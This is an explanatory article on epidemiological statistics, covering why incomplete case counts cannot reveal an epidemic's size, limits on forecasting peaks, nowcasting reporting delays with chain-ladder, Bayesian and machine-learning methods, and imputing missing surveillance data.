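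The identity above is about expected counts, but real counts also vary by chance. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, studied a common statistical model in which this week's expected cases equal a constant plus φ times last week's cases, where φ acts as a reproduction number. Suppose φ is 0.8 and the constant is 5, so that cases average 25 a week. If clinics report each case with a probability of 40%, an analyst who treats the reports as complete will, by their formula, estimate φ at about 0.52, because random losses weaken the correlation between one week's count and the next. Dividing every count by 0.4 doesn't correct the estimate, because rescaling the series doesn't change the correlation. The bias is small when cases vary far more than they would by chance alone, so it matters most for diseases that stay at a steady level.

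### Why counts cannot give the size of an epidemic

The cancellation that protects the growth rate also removes the information about size. If the ascertainment fraction has no effect on the trend, nobody can work the fraction out from the trend. The table shows three epidemics in the basic transmission model, each with a reproduction number of 1.5 at the start. (The number of people infected on the first day is in proportion to the population.)

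| Population at risk | Ascertainment fraction | Total infected | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 583,000 | 58,300 |
| 200,000 | 50% | 116,600 | 58,300 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 58,300 | 58,300 |

Two epidemics produce the same reported cases every day if one has a tenth as many susceptible people (S), infectious people (I) and people overall (N), but ten times the ascertainment fraction, the share of infections that are reported. New infections per day are β × S × I / N, where β is the transmission rate, so dividing S, I and N by ten divides new infections by ten, and the higher ascertainment fraction exactly makes up for it. Mathematicians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it produce the same data. *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020), a survey, finds that an analyst who sees an unknown fraction of the infectious people can recover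 the recovery rate and the product of that fraction and the number of infectious people, but not the fraction itself.

A census gives only an upper limit on the population at risk, because it includes people who are already immune or who live far from the outbreak. *A linear noise approximation for stochastic epidemic models* (2020) concludes that an analyst needs prior information to separate the population at risk from the probability of detecting a case.

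If the analyst does know the population at risk, the later part of the curve can help estimate what fraction of cases the health service reports. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that early growth depends only on β − γ, whatever that fraction is, but that the fraction becomes estimable as the outbreak matures. This is because immunity slows an epidemic only after a large share of people have caught the disease. If cases level off in a city of a million after 50,000 reports, and immunity is the cause, most infections must have gone unreported.

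A slowdown in reported cases does not show how many infections were missed if people have changed their behaviour, because a lockdown slows an epidemic too. *Visual explanation of country specific differences in Covid-19 dynamics* (2020) gives two models with the same reported cases. In one, immunity stops an epidemic that the health service mostly missed, and in the other, control measures stop a much smaller one. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) constructs a similar pair in a population of 20 million, both starting from 900 infections, with quite different reproduction numbers but identical daily confirmed cases. *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data* (Mielke and Christiansen, 2023) proves that even a constant level of under-reporting can be undetectable in a standard transmission model with an added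 latent stage.

The assumed reporting rate therefore affects the model's other estimates. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021) fitted the basic SIR model to New York City's cases from March 2020 under several assumed reporting rates, and the estimates of β and γ changed considerably with the rate.

Machine learning does not get around this, because an algorithm computes its answer from the data it receives. The three epidemics in the table produce the same data, so any algorithm, from a regression to a large neural network, must give the same answer for all three, and that answer is wrong for at least two of them. More counts of the same kind don't help. A network trained on countries that have done blood surveys can produce an estimate for one that has not, but the estimate assumes that clinics there miss cases at a similar rate. Bayesian models, which combine data with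 prior beliefs, give a range of estimates, but the prior largely determines where that range lies.

Li, Dushoff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics*, examined formulas that appeared to do something impossible, which was to estimate hidden cases from reported counts alone. Maruotti and colleagues had applied them to the 2022 mpox outbreak. The formulas come from ecology, where researchers mark animals, release them and count how many they catch again. In the simplest version, the minimum number of hidden cases is this period's count squared, divided by the previous period's count. Counts of 400 and then 440 give 484 hidden cases and an ascertainment fraction of at most 48%. Counts of 40 and 44 also give 48%. In a steadily growing epidemic, this upper limit is always 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the factor by which cases grow each period, regardless of the true fraction.

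Li and colleagues ran 80 simulated settings with true fractions from 5% to 60%, and the estimated bounds rarely contained them. They think the formulas seemed to work because ordinary growth rates give believable answers, between about 20% and 50%. Mark-recapture methods are sound when analysts can recognise the same patient in two separate lists, which routine case counts don't allow.

The model that Slater and Bebeziqi studied is a partial exception, because its ascertainment fraction is identifiable from the counts. In the example above, the variance of the reported series is 1.71 times its mean, whereas a fully reported series with the same week-to-week correlation would have a variance 1.37 times its mean. This difference makes it possible to infer that cases are missing, but only if chance variation in true cases follows the Poisson distribution exactly. A few people who each infect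 many others also raise the variance, and once the model allows for that, the fraction can become non-identifiable again. Slater and Bebeziqi reply that data from several regions can restore identifiability if the regions share some parameters, which is also an assumption.

*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) gives each age group its own ascertainment fraction, the share of infections that are reported. It fixes the day-of-the-week reporting pattern in advance, because estimating that pattern along with transmission could make the two hard to tell apart.

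### Information that can settle the size

Antibody surveys are the most direct way to correct incomplete case counts. If 20% of a random sample in a city of a million have antibodies, about 200,000 people have been infected. If the city has reported 10,000 cases, the ascertainment fraction is 5%. In the United States, antibody studies indicated nearly 200 million infections with the COVID-19 virus by February 2022 (Goldwasser, 2026, *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*).

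The calculation assumes that the people sampled resemble the population, which may not be true of blood donors, and that antibodies last until the survey. It also assumes an accurate test, because false positives can outnumber true ones when few people have been infected. A single survey gives only the average fraction since the epidemic began, so tracking changes requires repeated surveys.

CovidEstim, a model of the American epidemic, used antibody data to estimate R and the ascertainment fraction together. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) notes that CovidEstim often took ten hours to fit a single state. The paper put CovidEstim's published fractions into a faster method and obtained values of R within 0.1 of the original in several counties. This agreement supports the faster method but does not test the fractions, because both methods used the same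 ones.

Swab tests on random samples measure current infections and don't depend on who seeks a test. England's REACT-1 study ran 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022, and *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* compared its results with daily case counts. Cases lagged swab positivity by three days in 2020, led it by seven days in the first half of 2021, and lagged it by one day after that. A model that assumed the 2020 delay still held in early 2021 would have been wrong by more than a week. Random sampling is expensive, and it assumes people who agree to a swab are as likely to be infected as those who refuse.

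When an epidemic is growing, more of the people who test positive caught the infection recently, and people infected recently tend to have more virus in their samples. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* uses this to estimate growth from the amount of virus in random samples, without relying on the number of people tested. The method requires knowing how the amount of virus changes over the course of an infection.

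Deaths are easier to use because most countries already count some of them. If the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, is 0.5%, then 50 deaths imply about 10,000 infections some weeks earlier; if it is 1%, they imply 5,000. The method replaces one unknown fraction with another, so it works only when the fatality rate is estimated from other data. Estimates of the size of the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo use deaths and exported cases in this way.

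Borrowing a fatality rate from another country is risky. Goldwasser gives pre-vaccine COVID-19 death rates of below 0.01% for children and around 15% for people over 85, so applying an old population's rate to a young one will greatly underestimate infections. The rate also changes over time. Goldwasser cites an estimate that the share of reported cases that died fell from 3.6% for the original virus to 0.7% for Omicron. Goldwasser also found that the usual way to track such a rate, dividing recent deaths by the cases reported some weeks before, is biased when the rate is changing. The death count may also be incomplete, as it is in Ghana.

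Hospital admissions can be counted sooner than deaths. Přibylová, Eclerová and colleagues (2023), in *Using real-time ascertainment rate estimate from infection and hospitalization dataset*, combined positive tests with admissions in the Czech Republic to track the ascertainment fraction in almost real time. The calculation needs an outside estimate of how likely an infected person is to be admitted to hospital, so it is consistent with Mielke and Christiansen's proof. Vaccination, new variants and bed shortages all change that probability.

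### Limits that remain with perfect data

If every infection were counted on the day it happened, officials would know the epidemic's size and growth rate, but they would still struggle to predict when it would peak.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled Spain's first COVID-19 wave by adding a group of confined people to the basic transmission model. During a lockdown, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* per day, and confined people return to circulation at a rate *p*. If *p* is low enough, the epidemic peaks and declines. Otherwise it keeps growing, but more slowly, until immunity stops it. The curve of cases bends in both situations, so the bend doesn't show whether confinement will make the epidemic decline.

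With the values fitted to Spain (β = 0.425, q = 0.062, and infectious people recovering or dying at a rate of 0.021 per day), the epidemic never comes under control if *p* is 0.007, but peaks after about 87 days if *p* is 0.003. On day 18 of the lockdown, the number of infected people in the two epidemics differs by only 6%, and their growth rates are 0.132 and 0.124 per day. Ordinary noise in reporting would hide these differences.

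When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1 to 29 March 2020, it gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring about a peak. The 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April, which was consistent with the forecast. The conditions had also changed, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The end of the wave was also hard to forecast, and even with three weeks of data from after the peak, the forecast date for active cases to fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

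To show that poor data were not the cause, they generated error-free data from the model, using parameter values for which the epidemic is never controlled. Fitting the model to these data still gave a 3% chance of control and a wide range of possible paths. This is weaker than a proof of impossibility, because their fitting procedure assumed that the data contained noise of unknown size. That assumption is sensible for real counts, but it kept more possibilities open than perfect data strictly require. The model also assumes that everyone mixes equally and that *p* and *q* stay constant through the lockdown.

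Knowledge from outside the case counts can narrow the range, as it does for epidemic size. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final size stabilised only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes become scarce there from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then, and fixing it at a plausible date improved the estimates. Similarly, Drake (2005) reports in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* that the seasonal Harmattan winds of West Africa make the timing of meningitis epidemics highly predictable, but not their size. Castro and colleagues' conclusion applies best to epidemics that turn because people change their behaviour, and forecasters in real-time competitions have done badly at such turning points.

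Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, tried to measure predictability without choosing a model. They used permutation entropy, which depends on how often each ordering of neighbouring values occurs, and defined predictability as one minus the entropy. Three consecutive weekly counts can fall in six orders, such as low-middle-high or high-low-middle. In a series that rises every week, only one of the six occurs, so the entropy is 0 and predictability is 1. In pure noise, all six are equally common and predictability is 0. Because only the order matters, the score changes little if the fraction of cases recorded is constant, but it can change if that fraction varies.

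Scarpino and Petri applied a measure of predictability to more than 25 years of weekly data from American states on nine diseases, including measles, influenza and dengue. Predictability fell for every disease as the series grew longer, though most single outbreaks remained predictable. They varied the length of the series and did not score any forecasts, so the result does not show how many weeks ahead a forecaster can see. They attribute the fall to long series mixing periods with different dynamics. The measles data support this, since the pattern of cases changed and became less predictable after vaccination began. A model trained on decades of counts may therefore average over epidemics that no longer resemble the current one.

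Forecasts can be more accurate than the score implies, because the method uses only past counts, while a forecaster may also know about a vaccination campaign or a new variant. Later work confirms that predictability varies within a single disease. AMJ's *Infectious Disease Forecastability and Forecasts* describes a California study in which forecastability scores for influenza-related hospital admissions ranged from 19.5% in the 2021–22 season to 41.6% in 2017–18. Larger seasons scored higher, but the periods spanning the 2009 influenza pandemic scored lower than their size would suggest. Outbreaks may therefore be harder to forecast when a virus is new, which is when forecasts matter most.

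Rosenkrantz, Vullikanti and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limitations on efficiently forecasting certain epidemic measures in network models*, found that exact forecasts are also limited by the amount of computing they require. In a network model, each person is a point, each contact is a line, and each line has a probability of passing on the infection. If someone has two infected contacts, with transmission probabilities of 3/4 and 1/2, the chance of escaping infection from both is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the chance of infection is 7/8. A computer can quickly find the probability that at least a given number of people will be infected at the next time step.

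The same question is #P-hard two steps ahead, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists for such problems. Computing the probability that new infections peak at a given time is #P-hard even one step ahead. These results hold when the forecaster knows the whole network and every probability, and some of them hold for networks in which a few people have very many contacts, as in real societies.

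#P-hardness matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it concerns exact answers on the worst possible networks. Rosenkrantz and colleagues note that methods that work well in practice may exist, and the obvious one is simulation. If a forecaster simulates the epidemic 10,000 times and hospitals overflow in 2,000 of the runs, the estimated probability is 20%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Very rare events need far more runs. The University of Virginia Biocomplexity Institute, where several of the researchers work, reaches the same conclusion in *Simulation-based Forecasts Best, Study Finds*. A more immediate obstacle is that nobody has the true contact network of a country. *Algorithms Using Local Graph Features to Predict Epidemics* (2021) points out that it is not clear which type of network model to use, or how much a small error in the network would change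 the prediction.

Simpler models avoid the computational barrier. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, treat an outbreak as a branching tree in which each infected person infects a random number of others. They calculate the probabilities of future reported counts directly, without running thousands of simulations. Their results closely matched simulations of an influenza-like epidemic with California's age structure, in which the health service found 20% of cases. The method assumes that nearly everyone is still susceptible, so it suits the first weeks of an outbreak and becomes inaccurate as immunity builds up. The forecaster also has to supply the fraction of cases detected, or a prior for it.

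## Estimating current cases when reports arrive late

Analysts can estimate reporting delays from the case counts themselves, but they need other data to estimate the share of cases that a health service detects. Late reports eventually arrive, so an analyst can compare early counts with the totals they later reached to see how long reports usually take. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) treats late reports as temporarily missing data. Nowcasting uses the pattern of past delays to estimate the current total before all the reports arrive.

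Many agencies do something simpler and leave out the latest figures. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *An application of nowcasting methods* that England's official norovirus statistics omit the most recent week. Where reports are slower, more data has to be left out. In Thailand in 2014, dengue reports took between one and 50 weeks to become available for analysis, and only half arrived within six weeks. The forecasters in *Infrastructure and methods for real-time predictions of the 2014 dengue fever season* (2015) therefore discarded about three months of recent data and had to estimate current cases before they could forecast future ones.

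### From a table of reports to an estimate

Suppose that 50% of cases reach the ministry in the week they occur, 30% a week later and 20% two weeks later. At the end of week 3, the ministry has these reports:

| Week of illness | Reported in week 1 | Reported in week 2 | Reported in week 3 | Total so far | Share expected by now | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 51 | 34 | 170 | 100% | 170 |
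| 2 | | 100 | 60 | 160 | 80% | 200 |
| 3 | | | 120 | 120 | 50% | 240 |

Epidemiologists call this table a reporting triangle, after the shape of the filled cells. The raw totals fall from 170 to 160 to 120. Dividing each total by the share of reports that should have arrived gives 170, 200 and 240, so the apparent 29% fall is really a 41% rise.

The shares are estimated from the triangle. For weeks 1 and 2 together, 185 cases were reported in the week of illness and another 111 a week later, so the count grew by a factor of 296/185 = 1.6. Over the next week of reporting, week 1's count grew from 136 to 170, a factor of 1.25. Multiplying 120 by both factors gives 240. Insurers developed this calculation, known as the chain ladder, to estimate claims that had not yet reached them. A real analysis would use many more weeks of data.

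Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, turned the chain ladder into a software package for health agencies. To give a range as well as a single number, the program makes nowcasts as of a series of past dates, using only the reports that had arrived by each date, and compares them with the reports that came in later. It uses the size of the errors to set the width of the range. The program also needs a separate rule for days with no reports yet, because dividing zero by any share would give an estimate of zero cases.

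Several agencies use some form of nowcasting, including the CDC, the UK Health Security Agency and Germany's Robert Koch Institute. Johnson and colleagues describe these agencies as exceptions and say that most others publish uncorrected figures or leave out the latest ones.

### Two ways the estimate goes wrong

The nowcast of 240 depends on 50% of cases being reported at once. If laboratories fall behind in week 3 and only 40% of cases are reported at once, the 120 reports represent 300 cases. The nowcast is then 60 cases too low, and it shows 20% growth since week 2 instead of the actual 50%. The week 3 figures do not reveal the error. The first sign comes a week later, when the ministry receives 108 late reports for week 3 instead of the expected 72, assuming the remaining reports arrive in their usual proportions.

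In November 2021, COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in the German state of Saxony, and their reporting suddenly slowed. Most of the nowcasting models in use produced estimates that were too low (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*). The project's organisers knew about the disruption and posted a warning on their website, but the models could not have detected it from the counts. Delays tend to lengthen when caseloads are high, so nowcasts are most likely to be too low when an epidemic is at its worst.

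When reporting delays change, analysts can reduce the resulting errors by estimating the delay from recent data only, as *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) does. But a short history makes the estimate noisier. Johnson and colleagues found that halving the past data used for German COVID-19 nowcasts increased errors by 8%, while doubling it reduced them by 6%. On English norovirus data, however, versions that used a longer history to estimate a separate delay for each weekday did worse than the standard version, probably because the delays had changed over that period.

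Downward revisions also cause errors. The basic chain ladder method only allows for late reports that add cases. In January 2022 the state of Bremen removed some faulty hospital records, and nowcasts made the day before were far too high.

Nowcasting corrects for late reports but not for cases that are never reported. If clinics eventually report only half of all cases, the triangle above looks exactly the same and the nowcast is still 240, even though 480 people fell ill in week 3. Xiang and Zhu (2026), in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts*, tested this in a simulation by deleting a quarter of outbreaks before they could be reported. The nowcasts recovered only the outbreaks that eventually entered the record, about 75% of the true number. A nowcast of 240 therefore means that the ministry will eventually count about 240 cases. As before, the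 size of the epidemic cannot be identified from the counts.

### Bayesian and machine-learning versions

Division takes no account of what happened in earlier weeks, while a Bayesian nowcast combines the partial count with an expectation based on them. Suppose the trend before week 3 pointed to about 200 cases, with a standard deviation of 40. A common method, the Gamma–Poisson model, represents this expectation with two numbers, 25 and 0.125, whose ratio is 200. It then adds the new evidence:

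expected cases = (25 + 120) / (0.125 + 0.5) = 232

Here 120 is the number of reports so far, and 0.5 is the share that should have arrived. Half of the 232, or 116, are still to come. Adding these to the 120 gives a nowcast of 236, with an 80% interval of about 218 to 255. This interval is calculated as if the 50% were known exactly. Fuller Bayesian models also estimate the delay, which usually widens the interval.

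The expected case count affects the estimate more when few reports have arrived. Suppose only 7.6% of reports arrive immediately and the ministry has 18. Dividing 18 by 0.076 gives an estimate of 237 cases, and one more report would raise it by 13. The Bayesian nowcast is about 216, because 18 reports are too few to move the estimate far from the expected 200.

Much of the research deals with reporting delays that change. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) shows that the share of dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro reported in the first week varied over time. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) extends NobBS (Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing), a widely used method that could not pick up fast changes in the delay. Other models estimate more than case counts. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023)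 estimates R from individual patient records, some of which lack a symptom onset date.

A simpler model can nowcast better than a more elaborate one. Mellor and colleagues nowcast English norovirus cases every Sunday through the winter of 2023/24. Repeating the previous week's figures gave an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 7.73, where lower is better. A Bayesian model of the epidemic and its delays scored 3.03. A generalised additive model, which fits one smooth curve across dates and another across delays, scored 2.29 and ran in 10 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for the Bayesian model. Part of its advantage came from narrower ranges, but Mellor and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian model's wider ranges may better reflect the real uncertainty. On the same data, Johnson and colleagues found that the chain ladder did worse than both models but far better than repeating the previous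 week's figures.

The norovirus study also included a model that ignored the latest week's partial reports and extrapolated from earlier weeks. It scored 4.57, so the incomplete reports were worth using. But in the week ending 14 January 2024, unusually few reports arrived on time, and both models that relied on them gave estimates that were too low, while the extrapolating model was unaffected.

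Machine-learning methods can estimate reporting delays from many characteristics of a case or place without a formula fixed in advance. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) uses them to model both how many events occur and how quickly they are reported. Expectation-maximisation estimates the unreported events with the current model, refits the model to the completed data, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

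### Eight methods in real time in Germany

Most nowcasting studies test methods on past data. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, Wolffram and colleagues organised a German comparison in which eight teams submitted nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, before anyone knew the final figures.

The target was the number of people hospitalised with COVID-19 over seven days per 100,000 inhabitants. Officials counted each patient under the date the health authority registered the positive test, but many patients went into hospital days later. This definition was meant as a compromise between timeliness and data quality, according to *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, but it made the delays worse. The same-day figure included only 50% to 60% of the eventual total. It was about 85% complete after two weeks and still rising after 70 days.

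Most of the models cut the weighted interval score, a measure of error, by roughly 80% compared with the uncorrected figures, and the best cut it by about 90%. Their uncertainty estimates were much weaker. Nearly all the ranges were too narrow, partly because most teams assumed that no report would arrive after about 40 days. The best model, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, allowed 84 days. It also used the number of positive tests and based its ranges on its past errors. But it assumed that a constant share of people who tested positive would need hospital care, so its nowcasts were too high when the milder Omicron variant took over in January 2022.

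An ensemble of the teams' submissions did best for the most recent days, which matter most to officials. For earlier dates, it kept the downward bias that most of the submissions shared. The study also understated how well the simplest approach, the chain-ladder model, could do, because its code contained a programming error. Johnson and colleagues later found the error, and their corrected version scored 12% better on the national figures.

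The German government based its COVID-19 restrictions on the raw same-day hospitalisation figure rather than a nowcast, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000. In Bremen, more than 75% of hospitalisations were in the data on the day itself, compared with less than 50% in Saxony. Once late reports arrived, a raw figure of 3 would therefore typically end up below 4 in Bremen but above 6, past the next threshold, in Saxony. Wolffram and colleagues accept that a legal rule needs a simple, unambiguous number, but argue that nowcasts give a fuller picture for every other purpose.

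### Whether more complex models do better

Xiang and Zhu tested whether more complex models perform well enough to justify the added complexity. They used official reports to the World Organisation for Animal Health, covering 46,860 outbreaks of highly pathogenic avian influenza and 72,690 of African swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. The records go back to 2005, but the analysis used only those from 2017 onwards. An outbreak enters the database only after someone detects it, a laboratory confirms it and the national government reports it.

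At the end of a week, the database contained 7.6% of the avian influenza outbreaks and 6.7% of the swine fever outbreaks that it would eventually list for that week. Four weeks later, it contained 78% and 71%. The slowest 1% of reports took more than 229 days to arrive for avian influenza and more than 382 days for swine fever.

Xiang and Zhu compared twelve methods, from the raw count and the chain ladder to Bayesian models and neural networks. At each of 78 weekly cutoffs between January 2024 and June 2025, they used only reports dated up to that point to estimate the counts for the latest week and the three before it. This keeps out most later information, but not any revisions to outbreak start dates, because the database stores only the final version of each date. Before looking at the results, Xiang and Zhu decided that a neural network would be worth adopting only if it beat the best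 of the simpler delay-correcting methods by at least 5% on the WIS.

| Method | WIS, avian influenza | WIS, African swine fever |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.215 | 1.683 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.175 | 0.949 |
| Neural network with the partial count | 0.229 | 1.612 |
| Same neural network without the partial count | 0.276 | 1.294 |

The neural network with the partial count combined a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with an estimate of the delay. It did 6.9% worse than the Bayesian model on avian influenza. On swine fever, the best of the simpler methods was a different Bayesian model, based on NobBS, which scored 1.536. The network did 4.9% worse. Adding information about which countries share borders or trade live animals changed the network's avian influenza score by only 0.4%.

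Gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, was the only method to pass the 5% test. It estimated the number of unreported outbreaks directly and beat the best simpler method by 18.5% on avian influenza and 38.2% on swine fever. The avian influenza gain came mostly from frequent reporters, reaching 26% among the 38 most active (counting each country's wild and domestic animals separately). The Bayesian model did better where there were almost no past reports.

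Much of the difference may come from how the models handled zeros. The final count was zero in 86% of the avian influenza instances that Xiang and Zhu scored, and the Bayesian model gave this outcome too little probability. A small correction, fitted on earlier data, improved the Bayesian model's score by 18.8% to 0.174, about the same as gradient boosting. The neural network was still 17.4% worse than the Bayesian model after the same correction. Xiang and Zhu made these corrections after the main test, so the results are weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but they still suggest checking a simple model's probabilities before replacing it.

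For the newest week of avian influenza data, the neural network scored 24.7% worse with the partial count than without it. Only 7.6% of outbreaks had been reported by then, so a small error in the assumed share becomes a large error in the total. With the count, the network scored 3.3% better one week later and 56.5% better three weeks later. For swine fever, where reports arrive more slowly, the partial count did not help until the third week after the week being estimated. Xiang and Zhu recommend measuring the delays in each system and correcting only from the point where correction helps.

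The 80% intervals from gradient boosting contained 93% of all avian influenza outcomes, but most of those outcomes were zeros, which are easy to predict. Where there were outbreaks to count, the intervals contained 71%, compared with 79% for the Bayesian model. The models also performed poorly in places they had not been trained on. When Xiang and Zhu left the Americas out of the training data, the Bayesian model's 95% intervals contained only 66% of the outcomes there, so a country that has just started reporting should not rely on a model trained only on data from other countries.

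Even so, the nowcasts were much more useful than raw counts for deciding where to look. If an agency could check 20 country groups a week, choosing those with the most reported outbreaks would find 25% of the groups with outbreaks still to be reported, while choosing by nowcast would find about 65%. The Bayesian model, gradient boosting and the neural networks all found between 62% and 65%. However, the whole test replayed past data, and in the simulations, the results were worst calibrated when reporting changed suddenly.

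### Nowcasting which variant is spreading

Health agencies also need genetic sequences from patient samples to know which variants of a virus are spreading. Laboratories sequence only a small share of positive tests, and the results often take weeks. As with changes in testing, a delay that affects all variants equally does not bias estimates of each variant's share, but it leaves very few recent sequences to base those estimates on.

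*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 19 February 2025. In the data available that day for the United States outside California, the share of a new variant called 25A seemed to jump from below 25% to 50% in a week, but the complete data later showed a much more gradual rise. In California, the latest week with any data had only one sequence, so other variants appeared to collapse.

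Their study covers the first season of a variant forecast hub, from October 2024 to June 2025. Each week, teams estimated each main variant's share of infections in each state, from 31 days before the submission date to 10 days after it. The organisers scored only days for which no sequences had yet arrived, so that teams gained nothing by copying early, noisy data. They also classified later sequences using the variant definitions that applied on the submission date.

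The evaluation compared five models with a baseline that pooled all the country's sequences and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, no model clearly beat the baseline. The closest was from the University of Massachusetts. Its single best estimates had 0.3% more error than the baseline's, and its full range of estimates had about 1% less. The transformer model did consistently worse, possibly because its developers designed it for forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

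Pooling probably worked because most states had so little data. Between September 2024 and June 2025, California supplied 9,220 sequences, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each, too few to estimate a separate trend for each state. The two models that covered only California beat the baseline by 1% to 2%. They used the state's own laboratory network, which provided more data than the national database and provided it sooner, so the small gain may come more from the data than from the models. The baseline's advantage may not last, since MacArthur and colleagues report that it has done worse in more recent nowcasts.

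In the three states that MacArthur and colleagues examined closely, the models' errors were generally largest in the first weeks after the new variant 25A began to spread, and shrank as it became common. The hub did not ask for estimates of 25A until 5 February 2025, because before then too few of the available sequences were labelled 25A.

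## Experiments with missing data and substitute signals

Nowcasting helps with late reports, but some reports never arrive. To measure how much this matters, researchers remove data from a complete dataset and see how much worse the predictions become. Others have tested whether information from outside clinics, such as internet searches or traces of virus in sewage, can replace the missing reports.

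### Deleting, delaying and distorting the data

A simulation can delay and remove data in the same order as a real reporting system. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* starts with the true daily infections, shifts them to later dates to represent the reporting delay, and then keeps only a random share of them. Turning off either step shows how much harm the other does on its own.

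In *SL-BiLEM*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) damaged data from small outbreaks and compared two models on it. Their own hybrid combines a transmission model with a learned component for how people change their behaviour as cases rise. The other model is a temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network. The table shows how much each model's error grew compared with its error on undamaged data.

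| Damage to the data | Hybrid model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of observations missing | +2% | +12% |
| 20% of observations missing | +4% | +28% |
| One-day delay | +9% | +15% |
| Two-day delay | +18% | +38% |
| Random errors of ±10% | +16% | +22% |
| Random errors of ±20% | +33% | +51% |

Doubling the share of missing data more than doubled the increase in the network's error. A two-day delay harmed both models more than losing a fifth of the observations. A model can estimate a missing day from the days on either side, but a delay removes the newest days, which have no later data to help estimate them. The hybrid probably did better because its equations limit how an epidemic can develop between two known points. But Wang and colleagues were testing their own hybrid, and the outbreaks were tiny. Two lasted 14 days each, on a cruise ship and in a British boarding school, and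 the third dataset came from schools in Illinois. Modeling an epidemic in a country where a fifth of clinics stop reporting for months is much harder.

Forecasts can fail when a data series is too short, even if no values are missing. *Model distinguishability and inference robustness in mechanisms of cholera transmission* (2016) simulated cholera epidemics with five transmission models and used each model to forecast all five epidemics, for 25 forecasts in total. With 30 days of data, only one forecast got both the timing and the size of the peak right, and 11 predicted exponential growth past day 100. With 50 days, 16 roughly followed the decline. The model used to generate an epidemic did not always forecast it best.

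Although COVID-19 was spreading locally in Australia in July 2020, reported cases seemed to have fallen between 25 and 30 June because recent reports were incomplete. Forecasters corrected for the delay, but their 8 July forecast still predicted a decline. Its range was much narrower than those of their other forecasts, and every later daily count was above the forecast (*Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response*). *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* reports that large data revisions are associated with worse forecasts, and Memon and colleagues report that delays do the most harm near turning points.

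### Filling the gaps

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. If a clinic reported 40 malaria cases in May and 60 in July, an analyst might enter 50 for June. More elaborate methods also use the figures from neighbouring clinics.

Imputation can work well when the gaps are short and the surrounding data are good. *A Comparison between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models* (2023) deleted seven weeks of Rio de Janeiro's central district counts for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. Its model estimated the missing counts closely, and most of the true values fell inside the 95% intervals. No gap was longer than three weeks, and the researchers left the other districts' data intact.

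*Addressing missing values in routine health information system data* (Feng, Hategeka and Grépin, 2021) found that only 5,510 of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's roughly 18,000 health facilities reported outpatient visits every month from January 2017 to October 2020. A quarter missed at least four months in a row.

The researchers examined how missing reports varied by province, facility type, season and other features. Following the same pattern, they deleted between 5% and 30% of the monthly reports from the 5,510 facilities with complete records, then filled the gaps using seven methods. They tested whether an analysis of the filled data still correctly estimated how much visits changed after the pandemic began in March 2020.

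| Method | How it fills a gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all facilities that reported that month | Biased even with 5% missing |
| Exclusion and interpolation | Drops facilities with three or more missing months in a row, then interpolates the other gaps | Biased even with 5% missing |
| k-nearest neighbours | Weighted average of the ten most similar records | Accurate up to 20% missing, then badly biased |
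| Random forest | Prediction from many decision trees | Accurate up to 20% missing, but unstable |
| Seasonal decomposition | Removes the seasonal pattern, fills the gap, adds the pattern back | Accurate up to 20% missing, less stable beyond that |
| Multiple imputation (two versions) | Makes several plausible estimates and combines the results | Most accurate and most stable |

Every method began to produce wrong results when 30% of the data were missing. In 2020, about 20% of monthly reports from health posts were missing, compared with about 5% from health centres and hospitals, so health posts were already close to that level.

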